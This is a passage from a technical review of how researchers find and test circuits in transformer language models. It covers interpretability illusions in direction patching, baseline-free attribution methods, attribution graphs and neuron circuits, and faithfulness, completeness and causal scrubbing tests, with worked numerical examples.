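For the MLP, the disconnected part is the part of the direction that its output weights map to zero. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden activations can't affect anything later. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so the researchers defined the connected part there as the part that can affect the three name movers' queries.

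In the residual stream, the connected part produced nearly all of the full direction's effect. In the MLP, it produced less than a third, and patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect didn't depend on anything the layer had learned. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

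Alternatively, the MLP may really carry the position, in two parts that normally cancel. The three-unit network can also be described this way. Patching along *h*₁ plus *h*₂ raises the output by 4, patching along *h*₁ minus *h*₂ lowers it by 4, and patching both directions leaves it unchanged. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely that almost every intervening MLP would contain signals that cancel so exactly.

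### The reply and the checks that follow

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a good direction may include a disconnected part. Their example is *h*₃, the unit that carries *x* in the three-unit network. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20 percent of the full effect, so the test for an illusion would wrongly reject *h*₃.

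That figure depends on the length of the vector. Wu and colleagues left the connected part shorter than 1, and say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the apparent illusion larger. In fact, rescaling gives an output of 5, the full effect. But the misleading direction's connected part points the same way, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, which has only one output. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs.

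Their other objections concern the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can halve without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that halving it is still a large effect for one component, because three such components together could reverse the answer. Neither measure settles the dispute, because one counts changed answers and the other tracks the size of the change in logit difference.

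A stronger objection applies to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's recall of facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only returns the source's answer. The IOI experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names, objects, places and templates.

Despite the disagreement, both teams found the position signal in the same place. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, the direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached about 70 percent interchange intervention accuracy, compared with 4 percent in the MLP. No single head in layer 8 scored above zero, and the two S-inhibition heads in that layer together scored less than 20 percent, so the signal seems to be spread over many heads. Geiger, who led the work on DAS and co-wrote the reply,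 also became a coauthor of the original paper for its 2024 conference version, which adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

The exchange suggests several checks for anyone who finds a direction this way:

- Patch the whole component as well. If the direction works and the whole component doesn't, either the direction uses a dormant pathway or the component contains signals that cancel.
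- Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, rescale what remains, and patch again. A large loss of effect is a warning, but not proof of an illusion.
- Search the residual stream first. Everything that earlier layers pass on at that token position goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch there.
- Train on many pairs and test on new names and templates.
- Report both the change in logit difference and the percentage of answers that change.
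- Repeat the search with random weights in the component. If it still finds an effective direction, the original result says little about what the component learned.
- Check what the component writes to the residual stream after the patch. In the layer 8 MLP, the patch produced a strong position signal that was barely present in normal runs.

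## Finding circuits when no matched input can be built

Matched pairs are easy to build from templates and hard to build from most other text. Researchers run into four main problems:

- **Natural text.** Changing "dull" to "gripping" in a film review doesn't make the review positive if its other sentences still complain about the acting. Rewriting them all changes much more than the sentiment.
- **Unequal lengths.** Patching needs corresponding tokens. Haklay and colleagues get around this with labelled spans, but only where the spans come in the same order in every prompt.
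- **Long answers.** The logit difference compares two tokens, and a page of generated text has no single wrong token to subtract.
- **No clear opposite.** Some questions are more useful than others for training a model, but no particular word makes a question useful, so there is nothing to swap.

Researchers without a matched input usually still need a baseline to compare activations with. An activation of 5 is informative only if we know what it would otherwise have been. Alternative methods differ mainly in their baseline, which may be random noise, an average over other inputs, or zero.

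### Comparing groups of examples

When no known edit would reverse a property, it may still be possible to score examples for that property and compare high scorers with low scorers. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) did this for the usefulness of training data in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 11,679 multiple-choice science questions and gave each question three scores. The margin score is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, averaged over training. The error score is the size of the model's mistake early in training. The alignment score measures whether training on the question would move the weights in the same direction as training on a separate validation set.

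They then looked for circuits as follows:

1. Rank the questions by one score and take the top and bottom 15 percent, which gives two groups of 1,751.
2. Corrupt each question by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings. This keeps the length the same.
3. Use EAP-IG, the averaged-gradient method, to estimate how much each edge affects the right answer's lead over the best wrong one.
4. Combine the estimates within each group and keep the 250 strongest of the model's 84,715 edges.

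Lee and colleagues find each circuit by comparing questions with noisy copies of themselves, so it can include edges that the model uses to answer any question. They say that contrasting the groups reduces the influence of components that every question needs, but their procedure doesn't subtract one group's results from the other's.

The overlaps suggest that it does. Any two of the six circuits shared between 28 and 55 percent of the edges that appeared in either. The highest overlap, 55.3 percent, was between the circuits for high-margin and low-error questions, which are largely the same questions. Even the least similar circuits had about 110 edges in common, while two random sets of 250 edges would overlap by less than 0.2 percent. Lee and colleagues nevertheless take the overlaps as evidence that the circuits are distinct.

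The researchers also tested whether a circuit's activity on a question predicts the question's score. They measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen high-scoring question activates the circuit more than a randomly chosen low-scoring one does, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Circuit from | Predicting margin | Predicting error | Predicting alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
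| High-margin questions | 0.648 | 0.354 | 0.457 |
| High-error questions | 0.327 | 0.673 | 0.551 |
| High-alignment questions | 0.384 | 0.606 | 0.569 |

Each circuit predicts its own score only slightly better than chance. The alignment circuit predicts error better than it predicts alignment. The error circuit also predicts margin better than the margin circuit does, because its 0.327 for margin becomes 0.673 when reversed, compared with the margin circuit's 0.648.

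Ablation had a much larger effect. When the researchers disabled a circuit, the new scores had almost no correlation with the original ones, whereas disabling 250 random edges left a correlation of about 0.9. But disabling the high- and low-error circuits lowered the average error score by almost the same amount, 0.637 and 0.636. The model clearly depends on these edges, perhaps to answer questions at all. Ablating only the edges that the two circuits don't share would be a better test of whether either circuit is specific to its group.

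### Splitting activations around an average

Contextual decomposition takes an average activation as the baseline and follows each component's departure from it through the network. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, adapted the method to transformers. For each attention head, they split the activation into two parts:

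relevant part = activation − average activation

irrelevant part = average activation

Later layers process both parts, using rules that keep their sum equal to the real activation. Suppose an activation is 5 and its average is 3, so the relevant part is 2 and the irrelevant part is 3. If a layer doubles its input and adds 1, the parts become 4 and 6. The rule then splits the added 1 between them in proportion to their sizes, giving 4.4 and 6.6, which add up to the true output of 11.

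Attention requires a more debatable choice, because it multiplies queries by keys. The rule counts only the product of the two relevant parts as relevant. If a query is 2 + 3 and a key is 0 + 3, where the first number in each sum is the relevant part (the departure from the average), the full product is 15. The query's departure from its average contributes 6 of that, but the rule assigns all 15 to the irrelevant part because the two relevant parts multiply to 0. The decomposition can therefore give a part the wrong share even though the parts always add up exactly.

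To find a circuit, Hsu and colleagues start at the output and select the heads whose relevant parts contribute most to it. They then look for the heads that contribute most to those, and so on, pruning unnecessary heads. On IOI, the greater-than task and a task about completing Python documentation, they compared the results with circuits that researchers had found by hand. The average AUC was 0.97, where 1 would mean that every head in the hand-found circuits ranked above every other head. The search took seconds, while ACDC often took hours. At the same size, though, the hand-found circuits reproduced the models' behaviour better.

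Those averages came from templated sentences with names or years swapped, so someone still had to know what to swap. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, removed this requirement in order to study how Llama models classify the sentiment of Indonesian text. They averaged each head's activations over ordinary examples, with the same number from each label.

The balance matters because an average over unbalanced data leans towards the more common label. For example, a head might output +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. If 80 percent of the reviews are positive, its average output is 0.6, so the relevant part is 0.4 on a positive review and −1.6 on a negative one. If half are positive, the average is 0 and the relevant parts are +1 and −1.

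Nur'aini and colleagues also score heads differently from Hsu and colleagues, who used the size of a head's contribution regardless of its direction. That earlier score helped find the negative name movers in IOI, but on natural text a large contribution may have nothing to do with the label, so the new score is the head's contribution to the right label minus its average contribution to the other labels. This favours heads that support the right label, so a circuit built this way will tend to omit heads that work against it.

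The resulting circuits contained an average of 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and 53 of the 672 heads in the 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives results on Indonesian text as percentages of the full model's accuracy.

| | Circuit, 1B | Random other heads, 1B | Circuit, 3B | Random other heads, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy kept with only these heads | 81% | 43% | 73% | 38% |
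| Accuracy lost without these heads | 53% | 14% | 54% | 4% |

The smaller model labelled about 74 percent of Indonesian texts correctly, so keeping 43 percent of that accuracy means getting roughly 32 percent right, about the same as guessing among three labels. The losses are better evidence that the circuit's heads matter. On Buginese, the smaller model got only 39 percent right. The Indonesian circuit kept 103 percent of that accuracy, but random heads kept 88 percent, so the measure is nearly useless when a model has so little accuracy to lose.

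This version still needs labels and a short list of possible answers. Nur'aini and colleagues acknowledge that using it on open-ended text would first require some equivalent of the direction from wrong labels to the right one.

### Following information through one run

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, do without a baseline altogether. They use the fact that the residual stream is a sum, and score each vector in the sum by how close it is to the total:

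closeness = size of the total − distance from the vector to the total (or 0, if this is negative)

importance = closeness ÷ combined closeness of all the vectors in the sum

Size and distance here are sums of absolute values. For example, the vectors (3, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (4, 2), which has size 6. Their distances from this total are 2, 5 and 5. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives closeness scores of 4, 1 and 1, so the first vector gets two thirds of the importance.

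The search starts at the last layer, at the token where the model makes its prediction. It keeps every incoming edge that carries more than a set share of the importance, such as 3 percent, then repeats this step at the places those edges come from. It splits each attention head's output by the token position each piece came from and treats the attention weights as fixed. The search only needs activations from one forward pass. Ferrando and Voita processed 50 IOI examples in 5 seconds, compared with a published time of 8 minutes for ACDC.

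The method can assign zero importance to a vector that opposes the total, even though that vector changes the result. For example, (5, 2) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 2), but the second vector has an importance of zero. The method may therefore miss components that work by cancelling others.

On IOI, the routes included most of the heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, along with several general-purpose heads that were active on nearly every sentence. When Ferrando and Voita subtracted how often each head appeared in the routes for sentences with three different names, the general-purpose heads disappeared. Previous-token heads mostly cancelled out too, because the model uses them on both kinds of sentence.

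Patching studies of the greater-than task had replaced the starting year with one ending in 01, but the same heads appeared in the routes for both the original and the replacement. When the year ended in 00 instead, the heads known to handle the comparison became less important. Ferrando and Voita explain that a model still has to rule out some endings when the starting year ends in 01, and conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the chosen template.

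But the two results don't necessarily conflict. A head may be equally active after 1842 and 1801 but pass on different information, leading later layers to favour years above 42 in one case and above 01 in the other. Patching would detect this difference, which a count of how often the head is active would miss. The choice of template also matters less in some settings. Pomerants and colleagues found that it mainly changed the size of their protein circuits.

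### Attribution graphs

Whole attention heads and MLP layers often serve several functions, which makes a circuit from a single prompt hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) addressed this by building graphs from learned features. It used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activation they receive. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer, with a small number of active features in place of thousands of neurons. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues prefer, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

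Swapping every MLP layer for transcoder features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so the easiest cases didn't count. A circuit in a model that disagrees half the time would be poor evidence about the original, so the researchers build a corrected copy for each prompt they study:

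1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the true value is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the error term is 0.8.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had in the original run.
4. Calculate each edge by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the strength of its connection to the later one. With everything else fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
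5. Discard the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically removes 90 percent of the nodes and 20 percent of the explained behaviour.
6. Group and label the remaining features, then change some of them in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, however good or bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder that predicted zero everywhere would match, because the error terms would supply everything. Error terms have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show where their contribution came from. If much of the output depends on them, the graph may omit important steps. The interventions in step 6 are therefore essential. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of their interventions generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

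One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the last three words of the name to features that promote that word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show because the attention patterns are fixed. A graph of the IOI circuit would leave out much of the explanation for the same reason, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

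Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open-weight models. The accompanying library, described in Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* (2025), works on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It needs only one prompt and a set of trained transcoders. By default it explains the most likely next tokens, but users can also have it explain the difference between two logits.

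### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and their error terms are hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research lab Transluce, avoids both problems by using the model's own MLP neurons. In January 2026, Transluce's researchers showed that MLP neurons can give small circuits if the search uses the hidden units inside each MLP layer. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's outputs to the residual stream, which required circuits about 100 times as large.

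The researchers also used a different gradient method, RelP. It needs one backward pass, in which it treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each activation function as constants. Where the model multiplies two numbers, RelP halves their gradients. For 3 × 4 = 12, multiplying each number by its full gradient would give 12 for each, or 24 in total. Halving the gradients gives 6 for each, which adds up to the correct 12.

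The score for a neuron depends on whether there is a matched input:

with a pair: (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

without a pair: clean activation × gradient

The second formula is the first with zero as the corrupted activation, so paired and unpaired searches can be compared on the same task. The researchers compared them in Llama-3.1 8B on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". With pairs, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all the behaviour. The researchers set the other neurons to their average activations but left the attention heads working normally, so the result doesn't mean that 200 neurons can do the task alone.

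Without pairs, hidden neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the other units tested, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than averaged gradients did. This is good evidence that the search can work without a second sentence. But the researchers still compared two answers, subtracting the wrong verb's logit from the right verb's, which is possible only where someone can name the wrong answer.

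The team dropped this second contrast too when they studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They explained the sum of the five highest logits and found 257 neurons with high scores. From these they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name other states' capitals. The researchers chose the factor separately for each group, which made a change easier to produce.

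Changing the activation of a single neuron from the capital group had a consistent effect across 50 such questions, and in most of them it switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Edges are harder to simplify than neurons. In the agreement tasks, reaching 80 percent faithfulness took about 100,000 edges, far too many for a person to read.

### Comparing the methods with patching between pairs

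The table summarises what each method requires and how researchers have tested its results.

| Method | What to prepare | Main computing cost | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching between pairs | aligned inputs, usually with a right and a wrong answer | one run per patch, or a few passes with gradients | every patch is an intervention; gradient estimates need checking |
| Group contrast | a score for every example | training to get the scores, then gradients for each example | ablation, but with similar effects for both groups |
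| Contextual decomposition | labelled examples in equal numbers | seconds for small models | ablating the chosen heads, or all the others |
| Information flow routes | one prompt | one forward pass | none from the search itself |
| Attribution graphs | one prompt and trained transcoders | training the transcoders, then a backward pass for each node | changing features in the original model |
| Neuron circuits | one prompt and the outputs to explain | one backward pass to score the neurons | ablation, and changing groups of neurons |

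The published speedups aren't comparable. Ferrando and Voita compared their method with an ACDC search that took 8 minutes, while Hsu and colleagues found that ACDC often took hours.

Paired and unpaired methods also find different things. A search on a single prompt looks for whatever led the model to produce "Mary", so it can include a component that signals that the next word should be a name. Patching between two IOI sentences finds only what made the model produce "Mary" rather than "John", so it leaves out that component, which has the same effect in both sentences. The unpaired circuit may therefore be larger without being less accurate.

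Explaining a logit difference on a single prompt falls between the two. Taking the difference cancels the effect of components that raise the "Mary" and "John" logits equally, but not a constant bias towards one name. To cancel that bias, the researcher has to compare two inputs.

Few studies have directly compared paired methods with methods that need no matched input. On the MIB benchmark, information flow routes did much worse than EAP, but the benchmark tests circuits with matched inputs and so favours paired methods. Contextual decomposition did well against paired methods on templated tasks, but Nur'aini and colleagues had no paired circuit for natural text to compare with their own. Lee and colleagues compared their circuits only with random edges. For attribution graphs, there seems to be no direct comparison with paired patching on the same prompts.

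None of these methods solves the problem of long answers. An attribution graph explains one position in the text, so for a 300-token answer, researchers would have to build 300 graphs or decide which tokens matter. Longer prompts also activate more features, which makes each graph slower to compute and harder to read.

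## Testing whether the circuit explains the behaviour

Most search methods keep the highest-scoring edges, so they return a circuit whether or not it explains anything. To test the circuit, researchers run the model with everything outside it replaced and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The outcome also depends on several choices about how to run the test.

### Faithfulness

The usual score is faithfulness:

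faithfulness = (circuit score − fully corrupted score) / (full model score − fully corrupted score)

Each score is usually an average logit difference. The fully corrupted score comes from a run in which no edge keeps its clean activation. Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully corrupted model scores −1 and the circuit scores 3.25. The circuit scores 4.25 more than the corrupted model and the full model scores 5 more, so faithfulness is 4.25/5, or 0.85.

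A circuit that scored 5 would have a faithfulness of 1.2. It would outperform the full model, usually because it leaves out components that work against the answer. A circuit that scored −2 would have a faithfulness of −0.2, which is worse than having no circuit.

A score of 1.2 is good if the aim is to find what helps the model answer correctly, but not if the aim is to explain everything the model does. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for both aims. MIB therefore has both the circuit performance ratio and the circuit-model distance.

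Faithfulness tends to rise quickly as a circuit grows, but it reaches 1 only once the circuit includes many unimportant edges. Hanna and colleagues therefore chose the smallest circuit for each task that reached 0.85. These circuits contained an average of 0.71 percent of the model's edges for subject-verb agreement and 3 percent for questions about the colours of objects. The threshold is a convention, and passing it doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues found that one faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms.

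### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit half of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two routes to an answer and produces a logit difference of 4 with either route or both. A circuit containing only the first route matches the model exactly. But removing that route from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 and leaves the model's at 4.

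Wang and colleagues turned this into a test of completeness. For any set *K* of components in the circuit, they calculate:

incompleteness = |score of the circuit without *K* − score of the full model without *K*|

A complete circuit has a low score for every set of heads *K*. The IOI circuit's 26 heads form about 67 million sets, too many to test in full. The circuit passed on random sets and failed only on sets found by searching for the worst cases, so a completeness test that uses only random sets is weak.

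Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Removing components one at a time can't establish this. If either of two routes is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing, even though both belong in the circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore count a component as necessary if removing it changes the score after some other set of components has been removed. All 26 heads passed, although the weakest changed the score by only about 1 percent of the model's logit difference. The researchers could choose a different set for each head, which makes this test fairly easy to pass.

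### Choices that change the score

The result of the test depends partly on the metric. A circuit might preserve the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" but make the model predict "the" instead. KL divergence would reveal that change. The result also depends on the replacement values, because matched inputs, averages and zeros remove different information.

Researchers also have to decide which connections a selected component keeps. In an edge-level test, a component sends its real output only along the selected edges, and all other later components receive its corrupted output. In a source-level test, a selected component sends its real output along every outgoing edge. Suppose a circuit includes components A, B and C, with an edge from A to B but none from A to C. Only the source-level test lets A's real output reach C directly, so it gives the circuit a connection that its diagram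 leaves out.

Including every outgoing edge of a circuit's components can add many connections. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this increased one benchmark model's circuit from 30 listed edges to 587.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, gave the early demonstration that such choices matter. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87 percent of the logit difference in a source-level test with average activations:

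- Switching to an edge-level test gave substantially higher scores. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at particular token positions, had a median well over 100 percent.
- Replacing averages with activations from individual sentences lowered the scores, though the drop was statistically significant only in the source-level test.
- Scores also fell when the test ignored token positions.
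- Calculating the average activations from more sentences raised the scores.

The circuit's score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 500 percent, which average to 288 percent. On real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit differed from the model on many individual prompts, and matched it on average partly because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

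The same study shows that the correct circuit can depend on the replacement value. It used a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in this model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge isn't part of the circuit under that test, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which makes the edge essential. ACDC seemed to do poorly on such models when Conmy and colleagues used corrupted inputs because they compared its results with a list of the edges that matter under zero replacement.

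Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of test partly defines the task. For example, researchers should ablate with zeros if they want the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and with averages if they take that for granted. This is reasonable, but it means that a score such as "87 percent faithful" is incomplete without a description of the test. Changing the ablation can also reverse the ranking of search methods, so Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT to report several checks and matched baselines.

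### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which components and edges belong to a circuit. It doesn't test whether the researcher has correctly described what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter procedure that tests both:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm and match each of its steps to a part of the network.
2. Working back from the output, replace each matched part's activation with one from a random input that gives the same value at that step of the algorithm.
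3. Replace everything the hypothesis calls unimportant with activations from any random input.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and a researcher thinks it checks whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The first number passes this check in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so swapping the output of the part that checks it between the two inputs should make no difference. The third number should be irrelevant, so its value can come from any input. In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes every replacement that should be harmless under the hypothesis and expects no change, whereas in an interchange intervention the researcher changes a variable and expects a new answer.

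Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A description of how two important heads work preserved 88 percent of the performance, and a description of a third head preserved 84 percent. Combining the two descriptions preserved 72 percent. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

The standard account of induction heads preserved 35 percent in a model with two attention layers. The researchers raised this to 86 percent by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information through additional routes. They tested the account on text chosen because induction was likely to help, so the figure may not apply to ordinary text.

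Causal scrubbing can still accept a wrong hypothesis. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't show which one a component detects. Like faithfulness, it can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components working against the answer. One of the method's creators later wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field within months. The same person suspected that one reason few others adopted the method was that it makes explanations look bad.

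### Random circuits and statistical tests

A basic check is to compare a circuit's faithfulness with that of random circuits of the same size, since a score of 0.85 means little if the random circuits score 0.80. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until the circuit had enough edges. The published IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges.

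A random circuit the same size as the published one usually lacks at least a few of the published circuit's edges, and losing one important edge may be enough to break the behaviour. Beating random circuits therefore shows that a circuit isn't an accident, but not that it is complete or free of unnecessary edges.

Shi and colleagues therefore added three harder tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The researchers allowed a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
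- **Independence.** After the removal of the circuit, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the score more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path. To get a comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
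|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests are strict but possible to pass. Both circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test. About half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's edges could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

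The IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test, but that test removed heads instead of edges and allowed other heads to be removed first. The newer test removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so it may count a backup connection as unnecessary. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test didn't detect a violation in the data. A poor circuit could pass if there are too few inputs, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often that happens.

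They also found that removing any of the four published circuits from trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the model. But for IOI and greater-than, replacing every activation in the model with its value from the corrupted input did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. One possible reason is that replacing everything produces an ordinary run on another sentence, whereas replacing only the circuit's activations mixes inconsistent activations from two runs. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced activations with zeros instead.

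### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

If mismatched activations can distort a removal test, they can also distort a faithfulness score, which is measured by replacing the activations around the circuit. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They asked whether it can give the worse of two circuits of the same size a higher faithfulness score.

Each circuit received two scores, measured on separate sets of 100 prompts. The first was faithfulness, measured here with KL divergence from the full model. The second was held-out behaviour, the percentage of answers on which the circuit agreed with the full model or, for the greater-than task, the percentage of the circuit's answers that were valid years. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if one has better held-out behaviour but the other has higher faithfulness.

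They began without a search method. They took published circuits for four tasks in trained language models, replaced anywhere from one component to 75 percent of the components with others from outside the circuit, and compared the edited circuits. The table gives the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order. Resampling means taking the replacement activations from another prompt for the same task.

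| Task | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For greater-than, choosing the more faithful circuit under zero replacement was slightly worse than choosing at random. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit gave 25.5 percentage points fewer valid years on average. When the researchers swapped half of the published circuit's edges, the edited and published circuits were misranked under zero replacement in 26 of 30 comparisons. The edited circuits gave a valid year 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 99.7 percent for the published one.

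Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that search methods had found. They ran four methods 30 times on each task, took circuits of the same size as the published ones, and compared each with others from the same method. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in held-out behaviour, in percentage points, when the more faithful circuit was the worse one.

| Search method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
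|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs in the wrong order. Changing the metric didn't help much. Across all four methods, the error rate was 18.0 percent with KL divergence, 16.4 percent with the logit difference and 17.6 percent with a difference in probabilities.

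The resampling losses are small, however. Each circuit answered the 100 held-out prompts three times, with activations from three other prompts, so a gap of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. A different set of prompts might have reversed the order of many of these pairs. The two scores also measure different things. A circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still change an answer where the model gave two answers nearly equal probability, so the scores would sometimes disagree even without any distortion.

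To test whether distortion contributes, the researchers selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals on one set of prompts, then checked whether the successful selections also worked on the other set. This corrected 96 of the 100 rankings, including 49 of the 50 that came from resampling.

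Restoring most of the signals makes any circuit resemble the full model, so the small restorations are more informative. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough to reverse the ranking. This is good evidence that the replaced signals can determine which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that they caused the original mistake, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close ranking. To tell whether they caused it, we would need to know how often the same search reverses correct rankings. The 96 percent also applies only to selected cases, so it doesn't estimate what share of all misrankings comes from distortion.

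### Whether the held-out measure has the same problem

Running a circuit on its own requires giving everything outside it some replacement value. Geng and colleagues used resampling, which takes these values from other prompts, when they measured held-out behaviour, so their measurement may have the same distortion it is meant to detect. A circuit that they call worse may just be less compatible with activations from other prompts.

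Both scores used resampling for the 13.2 to 24.4 percent of discovered pairs, so the disagreement must come from the metrics and the prompts, perhaps because distortion affects probabilities and answers differently. It can't show which circuit is closer to what the intact model does. The rise from 4.4 to 53.4 percent on the greater-than task shows that zero replacement and resampling often disagree, but attributing this to a fault in zero replacement assumes that resampling is more accurate.

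Some evidence supports that assumption. The published IOI circuit agreed with the model on 99 percent of held-out answers, and agreement generally fell as the researchers swapped more of a circuit's components. Held-out agreement therefore detects serious damage to a circuit, but it can't reliably distinguish circuits whose scores differ by only a percentage point or two.

The study's ten semi-synthetic models provide a better check, because their designers gave each one a known circuit. The known circuits all scored at least 97.3 percent on held-out behaviour, so no edited circuit could beat one by more than 2.7 points. Any misranking with a gap of 5 points or more therefore placed an edited circuit above the known one. Zero replacement produced 364 such misrankings in 1,769 comparisons, average activations produced one, and resampling produced none. Because the correct ranking here doesn't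 depend on the held-out measure alone, the case against zero replacement is strong, and much stronger than the case against resampling.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism, and that restoring signals can supply information the circuit wouldn't compute. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without changing the conditions in which it works.

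### What to look for in a published circuit

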